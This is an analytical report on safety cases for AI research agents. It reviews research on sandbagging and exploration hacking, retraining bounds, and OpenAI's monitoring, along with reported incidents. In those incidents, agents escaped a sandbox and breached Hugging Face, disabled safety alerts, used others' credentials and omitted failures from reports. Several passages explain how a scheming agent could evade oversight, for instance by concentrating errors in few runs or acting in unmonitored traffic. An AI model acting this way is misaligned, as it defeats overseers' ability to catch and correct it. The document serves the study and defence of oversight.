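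Their results on countermeasures were more encouraging. Monitors could tell these models apart from models that were simply less capable, and fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden performance. The models were also less able to resist training on tasks with many separate tests than on multiple-choice questions, because partial credit provides more feedback. But Jang and colleagues say their monitors' success was expected, because the models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform. A model that developed the habit on its own might be harder to catch.

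They also looked for exploration hacking in leading models that nobody had trained to do it. It was rare when the models were told only that they were in training. It was more common when 12 models found information about their training in files. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information, and 17.9% when they contained the least. These scenarios were artificial, some gave the model a reason to underperform, and giving one bad answer is much easier than resisting a whole training run. Still, 17.9% is too high for a developer to assume that the problem is far off.

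### Removing the problem without finding it

A company might not need to know which models hold back if it can train all of them to stop. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect and remove sandbagging, a broader term for deliberate underperformance in training or in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tasks, and a second team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they got two right.

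Removing the underperformance was much easier: training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model. But this sometimes improved honest models too, so a rise in performance didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the actual task for now. However, they studied too few models to give a statistical guarantee, and models trained to underperform may be easier to fix than models with their own motive for doing so.

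This remedy also requires someone who can demonstrate the task. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains the limit with chess. Training a model on grandmasters' moves should bring it to grandmaster level if it is able to reach it, but the model may be capable of much better play, which grandmasters can't demonstrate. Once a company wants better work than people or trusted models can produce, the examples have to come from the untrusted model. Redwood suggests mixing in human work where possible, for example by inserting arguments written by people into debates between models. That would expose Bob to objections he had avoided, but only ones that people can think of.

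In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues studied the harder case in which the supervisor is weaker than the model. They report that combining fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning could reliably bring out full performance in mathematics, science and programming, even with imperfect supervision. This is probably the most encouraging result for the safety case, because it doesn't assume that the overseer can do the task.

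According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, reinforcement learning partly reversed the gain when the models could tell training from deployment. They learned to answer correctly in training but could still underperform in deployment. The method therefore requires training and deployment to look the same to the model, including details such as prompt formatting. The tasks were also short and single-step, whereas an agent may work for hours.

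### Training on the work itself

In online training, a company trains the agent on the work it does in deployment, so the company doesn't have to make training look like deployment. The debate-based sketch relies on online training, with the company retraining the agent after every k steps.

Retraining also addresses a more ordinary cause of drift, a change in the agent's tasks. Suppose a company trained its agent mostly on code for websites and then starts giving it code for medical devices. At first the agent makes mistakes that it never made in training. If the overseer recognises them, retraining corrects them, and nobody has to predict which new tasks will cause trouble. But the company must be able to tolerate the harm from mistakes the agent makes while it adapts.

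Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) makes this requirement precise. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions the model makes before retraining can correct for a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. A setting is low-stakes if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

The harm from a decision includes its later consequences. To measure it, Christiano imagines that the model makes that one decision and an aligned model makes all the later ones. The harm is how much worse the final outcome would be than if the aligned model had made that decision too. A badly written paragraph does little harm, because the next draft can fix it. Leaking the company's passwords could do great harm even if every later decision were perfect. Added up over all T decisions, these harms equal the total difference in outcome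 between using the real model and using an aligned one.

Researchers call this total difference *regret*. Christiano's target for low-stakes alignment is to keep it within

O(ρk√T).

The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Because of the square root, the bound on total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If the agent makes 100 times as many decisions, the bound rises only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls.

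Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for the usual training method when the loss is *convex*, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The loss of a neural network isn't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks if the aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, but his argument is informal. Retraining also doesn't address exploration hacking, because it can't reinforce good work that the agent never does.

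### The errors that retraining leaves behind

Christiano's bound assumes a perfect measure of good behaviour. Debate is at best nearly perfect, and allows a fraction ε′ of wrong answers even when training succeeds. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest a bound with an extra term:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term covers errors made during adaptation, and the second covers errors that the oversight method keeps allowing. The table shows both terms, ignoring constants, for ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001.

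| Decisions, T | Cost of adapting, ρk√T | Cost of remaining errors, ρε′T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million |

The loss from adapting equals the loss from remaining errors when √T = k/ε′ = 10,000, or T = 100 million. Beyond that point, the remaining errors cause more of the loss. Retraining more often would reduce only the loss from adapting, so a company that wanted to lose less would need better oversight or a setting in which each mistake does less damage.

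Even k = 10 is demanding for a busy company. With 9,000 code changes a week, day and night, the company would have to judge the changes and retrain the agent about every 11 minutes. If it retrained once a week, k would be 9,000, and the bound wouldn't fall below the worst possible loss, ρT, until after 81 million changes, which would take 9,000 weeks, or about 170 years. The real loss might be far smaller, but the company couldn't use the bound to show that before then.

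Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that successful cheating during training reinforces cheating, and that models also cheat outside tests. If the overseer approves a shortcut in Monday's work, online training makes the agent more likely to take it again on Tuesday. Online training can therefore make an agent worse if the overseer's errors are common enough or if the agent learns to look for them. For this reason, it seems premature to say that existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved, as one commenter on Christiano's essay does.

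### When the errors come together

The safety case also has to show that the remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, has an error rate ε of 0.001, and needs ten bad actions to sabotage a piece of research. It makes one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, only about one run in nine million has ten or more.

A company that made 1,000 runs would expect about 1,000 errors. If the agent chooses where to make them, it can make ten in each of 100 runs and none in the other 900. The average is still one error per run, but one run in ten ends in sabotage. No other arrangement could produce more harmful runs, because these 100 use up all 1,000 errors.

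A company relying on the average alone would have to reduce ε from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 to guarantee no more than one harmful run in 1,000. To match the rate of one harmful run in nine million that it gets when errors are independent, it would have to reduce ε to about one in a billion.

Online training makes it harder for a model to concentrate its errors, because the overseer evaluates every action. If the judge recognises the first few bad actions, retraining may prevent the rest. But with k = 10, all ten bad actions could happen before the first retraining. If the judge can't recognise them, the company has no reason to correct them.

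The number of bad actions needed for sabotage is also uncertain. If it is five instead of ten, sabotage happens in about one run in 275 even when errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues warn that continued training could make the agent more capable during deployment, so it needs fewer actions to do the same harm. Expert estimates made before deployment could then be out of date within weeks.

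The calculation also depends on the runs staying separate. If harm can build up across runs, an average of one error per run adds up to ten errors after about ten runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this, but an agent might interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues add that copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they make decisions in the same way.

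Some harm might not appear in the error count. There are usually many correct ways to write a program, and a few may make a later attack easier. An agent could always choose one of those without making an error. UK AISI calls this the *exploitable search* problem and wants methods that make the agent choose at random among good solutions. If one acceptable design in 1,000 helps an attacker, a random choice would select it 0.1% of the time, whereas a scheming agent could select it every time. Researchers don't yet know how to make a scheming agent choose at random.

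### When one action is enough

In a high-stakes setting, online retraining can come too late. An agent could do excellent work through every round of training and then cause irreversible harm with its first bad action.

This invalidates the safety case's claims that retraining keeps the error rate down and that the setting tolerates a few errors. Buhl and colleagues propose two ways to extend their argument, but say they are far from confident in either.

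Their first proposal is to apply something like online training to candidate actions, before the agent carries them out. The agent might propose several changes to the password system, and the overseer would judge each one. Training could then correct a bad proposal before it caused harm. Buhl and colleagues think this might be enough to stop the error rate from drifting, and that generating many candidates could reduce the expected loss further. Some errors would remain, because a dangerous proposal that looked safe to the overseer would still go ahead.

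A related idea from UK AISI is to combine many outputs so that no single answer determines the outcome. Suppose the company acts on the majority of three answers, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the errors are independent, the majority is harmful about three times in a million. But if a particular kind of request makes the agent misbehave, all three answers will probably be harmful together, and the chance of a harmful majority stays at 0.1%.

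The agent could also decline to act when it isn't confident. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that the declined cases then drop out of training, so the overseer may learn least about the most difficult ones. This approach also depends on the agent reporting its confidence honestly, which a scheming agent has no reason to do.

Buhl and colleagues' second proposal is to reuse the evidence about training. To rule out exploration hacking, developers may need a way to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. With one, they could create those situations in training instead of waiting for them to occur in deployment. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that people may be less likely to overlook severe errors than trivial ones, so the remaining errors might be mostly harmless. This is plausible for accidental mistakes, because a program that deletes a database attracts more attention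 than one that runs slowly. The argument is much less reassuring if the model is looking for a severe error that people overlook.

Control is most important here because it doesn't rely on learning from bad actions after they happen. Restrictions on what the agent can reach reduce ρ, the harm its worst decision could do. One example is the rule that two people must approve every change to the password system. UK AISI's list of open problems includes how to restrict what a system can do in the fraction ε of cases where it errs. A company that did this well enough would make its high-stakes setting low-stakes, so online training could be useful again.

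Some jobs can't be made low-stakes this way, such as responding to a cyberattack faster than people can approve the agent's actions. For those, the company would need either a much stronger argument about the agent's motives or a different way to do the job.

Even ordinary online training depends partly on control. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control from people, and Buhl and colleagues say that a developer may need evidence that the agent won't disable its own retraining. If the agent could disable it, there would be no upper limit on k or on ρk, the damage possible before anyone corrected the agent.

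## What developers can show for deployed systems

In 2026, developers were using agents for real research, although nobody had completed a safety case like the debate-based sketch. OpenAI has since begun to describe what a safety case for its own models should contain. It did much of this work after an incident in July, when agents being tested internally for hacking ability left their *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

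### An aim for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

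The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three main parts of OpenAI's proposal: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Containment limits what a model can reach. Monitoring should be sensitive enough to catch most misaligned actions, and able to alert a person and pause a run automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to keep records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them afterwards.

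Alignment training is the pillar closest to scalable oversight. Its main aim is to avoid rewarding models for cheating, so OpenAI suggests that people and agents check the training tasks, and that graders penalise models that exploit the test environment. Christiano's warning that punished models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly applies here. One guideline partly addresses this by recommending that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could learn to leave the plan out, and monitors would lose a useful clue. But a grader that sees only actions can still teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

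A safety case would also need an argument that these practices work well enough. For example, a developer would have to estimate how often its monitors miss a harmful action, and show that this many misses would be acceptable in that setting. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a company that followed all of them would still need a separate argument for letting its staff use the finished agent.

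### More trust after training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists four layers of protection across a model's life: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block certain actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI relies on different layers at each stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
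|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | Sandboxes with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Much more of the internet and of the company's code, messages and systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever outside users connect it to | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

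During training, OpenAI doesn't yet know much about a model's alignment, so it needs to contain the model. Containment is also practical at this stage because the model can do most of what training requires without the internet. Once employees want the agent to read their messages and change their code, every permission they give it weakens the sandbox. By then, OpenAI has also had more time to study how the model behaves.

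Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from control arguments to trustworthiness arguments as models improved. OpenAI makes a similar shift over the life of a single model. That shift is reasonable if good behaviour in a sandbox is good evidence about behaviour outside it. But a scheming model has little to gain from misbehaving in a sandbox, and its good record there could earn it wider access.

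The debate-based sketch avoids part of this problem by keeping its research agent isolated even in deployment and releasing only a paper. OpenAI's deployed agents have many more ways to do harm, so it would be harder to show that their surroundings could tolerate a given error rate.

OpenAI's answer is defence in depth, in which other layers limit the harm if one fails. If each of four layers failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a common cause, such as a badly configured environment, also disabled all four once in 100 attempts, they would fail together about 100 times as often. The July incident was closer to the second case, because the sandbox failed where OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) therefore discusses misalignment and safeguard coverage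 together.

### Replaying the July incident

The real response in July was slow. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the agents first tried to leave the test environment as early as 9 July, and the breach at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff did not find clues in their own logs until the following weekend.

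OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, dates the company's announcement to 29 October and notes that no independent party has published a validation of the replay.

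The result is encouraging, because missing even this attack would have revealed a serious flaw in the system, but it is much weaker evidence than a blind test. The engineers knew what had happened in July when they expanded the system, so they may have made it better at catching this attack than others. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitors. In the 2026 tests of weak-to-strong monitoring, agents that knew about the monitoring were substantially harder to catch.

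A replay of one incident doesn't measure false alarms either. A system that raised an alarm every half hour, whatever the agents did, would also have passed. The people who answer alarms would soon stop taking them seriously, and the replay couldn't test how those people would have responded.

Even a fair test would need many more cases. A monitor that catches only half of all attacks has a 50% chance of passing a test with one randomly chosen attack. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 90% of some class of attacks, a company would need it to catch 29 randomly chosen attacks from that class in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

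In a blind test, people who hadn't built the monitors would stage new attacks among the ordinary work, and the staff who answer alerts wouldn't know which were staged. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, called *oversight red-teaming*. A company would direct an AI system to subvert the company's own research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and check whether its everyday oversight detected the attempt.

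OpenAI already does something similar for containment. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries, or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These tests use capable attackers and aren't limited to old incidents. But testers may not get a model to try its hardest, an objection Leike has raised to control in general.

### A real escape in September

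A second incident is better evidence, because OpenAI didn't choose it. On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

One success is still a small sample, and it is subject to a selection effect because a company can report the escapes its monitors caught but may not know about those they missed. The public record would look the same if the monitors had missed a second escape and nobody had noticed it.

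A quick alert helps only if someone can stop the agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the targets OpenAI set in August. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November document, adds that a central control can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

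Most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. An agent that takes one action a minute could take about 60 actions in the hour these targets allow. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get from their sandbox to the breach. It would be too slow in a high-stakes setting, where the company has to block the action before the agent takes it.

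After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The case for control depends partly on how a company responds when it catches a model scheming, which tests of a model can't show. Redwood had predicted that a company would be much more likely to shut down a model it had caught scheming, but a sceptic could reply that managers under commercial pressure would carry on. OpenAI's managers did stop, at some cost to the company, although nobody had shown that the model was scheming. Finding a credible solution to scheming would probably take much longer than 11 days, so a sceptic could still doubt that managers would accept a halt that long.

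OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is a real burden but probably a bearable one, which fits Leike's view that monitors are cheap. The stricter isolation of research environments seems to have been a greater burden, since OpenAI says that it significantly delayed its research.

### A review from outside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

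OpenAI told the outside researchers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes. They also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Their review therefore doesn't contradict the replay, which used the expanded system, but the good results for that system come from OpenAI.

According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the researchers also estimated that the monitors could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5. If the monitors detect 80% of the harmful actions in the traffic they cover, and harmful actions are spread evenly across all traffic, the company would detect about 60% to 75% of them. If an agent can tell which traffic the monitors don't cover,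 it could take all its harmful actions there, and the company would detect none of them.

OpenAI says it has since closed much of this gap. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and most other settings inside and outside the company. Full coverage leaves no unmonitored deployments, where harmful actions would be easiest to hide, but it doesn't show how often a monitor checks a harmful action and fails to flag it.

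A random sample can help estimate how many harmful actions a monitoring system misses. OpenAI's system uses cheap checks first and sends suspicious activity to more expensive reviewers. Diario TI reports that it also sends them a random 5% of the activity that the cheap checks pass, because the company is still finding out whether those checks detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the cheap checks miss 20 harmful actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they miss only one, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated misbehaviour, but it is a poor defence against an agent that misbehaves once. Even when the sample includes a harmful action, the later reviewers still have to recognise it as harmful.

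The public knows less than OpenAI does about the weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they expect more openness in future reviews. Readers outside the company therefore have to take much of the safety argument on trust. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed list of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it.

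### Evidence about the agents themselves

OpenAI relies more on alignment once a model is in use, so it needs good evidence that its models are aligned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models during training and real use, and audits by other AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The company is fairly open about what each source misses.

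*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes fixed tests less reliable. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly thinking about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped show which model was safer, but they were less informative about how often a model would misbehave. The finding offers little reassurance about scheming models, which could show the opposite gap by behaving better in tests than in real use.

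Observing real use avoids some of this artificiality, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them. A stronger control layer can also make it harder to gather evidence about alignment, even though the two layers are meant to support each other. For example, if a safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to delete a file, the company may never learn how far the agent would have gone.

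Auditors can look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI's auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and invented replacement records without telling the user. The company plans to make auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. An audit that finds a problem is strong evidence, but the value of one that finds nothing depends on how good the auditor is.

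In October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a monitoring system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was investigating whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. Motives are hard to infer from such behaviour. In one case OpenAI has described, an agent disabled security alerts because it had applied a user's instruction too broadly. A control argument has to allow for the loss of the alerts whatever the reason, whereas an alignment argument depends on knowing whether the agent was confused or wanted to escape notice.

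The newest models appear harder to assess. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes several findings from the document OpenAI published with those two models. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent that omits a failed run from an otherwise accurate report creates a scalable oversight problem for its reviewer, whether or not it meant to deceive.

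thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to get harder. This seems right if the scores are the main evidence for safety. He accepts that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape, but doubts that this will last. OpenAI itself warns that evidence good enough for one generation may not be enough for the next. A safety case would then need new evidence for each model, and could not simply cite the last model's good record.

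### Why neither approach is enough yet

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. They also found that nobody had demonstrated a control safety case, although developers were applying control techniques to running agents. Either gap would be serious for a company wanting to make the joint argument.

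These statements are brief remarks in a review of related work, and a company might use a method without publishing it. OpenAI also says that its new processes include safety cases, but outsiders can't assess them without being able to read them. Developers may have the evidence, but they haven't yet shown it in a form that would settle the question.

The lack of debate in production matters less than it may seem, because experiments earlier in 2026 found that a single independent critique gave a judge almost all of debate's benefit, and developers already have models review other models' work. Developers still lack a measurement of how accurate that review is on long research tasks, where nobody can mark the answers. A company with this measurement could safely use a simple method, and a more elaborate method wouldn't remove the need for it.

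People are also becoming less able to provide an independent check. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says there is "really no choice" but to ask another copy of Astra to read what the first copy produced. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Relying on models in this way revives the objection that using AI to check AI is circular, and it weakens AI control's assumption that monitors won't collude with the agent.

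Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to keep people involved. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and ask those responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, development that depended on that work would stop until they could. The audits might slow research considerably, and someone who understands how a change is supposed to work can still miss a well-hidden flaw.

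Both approaches may get weaker as models improve. Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute expect control to fail at some level of capability. Scalable oversight is supposed to take over at that point, but experiments on it have used much easier tasks than alignment research.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises an argument by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it were far more capable than people could understand. Redwood's two lines of defence are meant for scheming models, whereas Altman and Brockman describe a loss of control without scheming. Even if a fully aligned system helped people to understand it and stay in charge, they would need some way to tell whether its explanations were true, a problem scalable oversight has yet to solve.

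### The developers' reply

Developers say they can slow down when the safeguards fall behind, but they don't claim to have solved these problems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that rapid progress had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI has since paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

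OpenAI's Altman and Brockman now propose a common rule requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show how well people and automated systems can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

Stopping development before it requires better methods is a good reply to the complaint that current methods won't work on superintelligence. A shared standard would also keep a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. OpenAI says it paused its training without knowing whether other developers held themselves to a comparable standard.

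The reply depends on someone recognising when the safeguards are no longer adequate, and that judgement is as difficult as the rest of the safety case. Redwood expects tests of the safeguards to become unreliable at some level of capability, so a threshold would have to be low enough to stop development before then. At OpenAI, a committee of its own foundation's board has final oversight of such decisions.

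The proposed thresholds are also hard to measure. OpenAI favours basing them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the threshold. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. An evaluator with the access that METR and Redwood had in July could check the figures, provided the company let it publish the result. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
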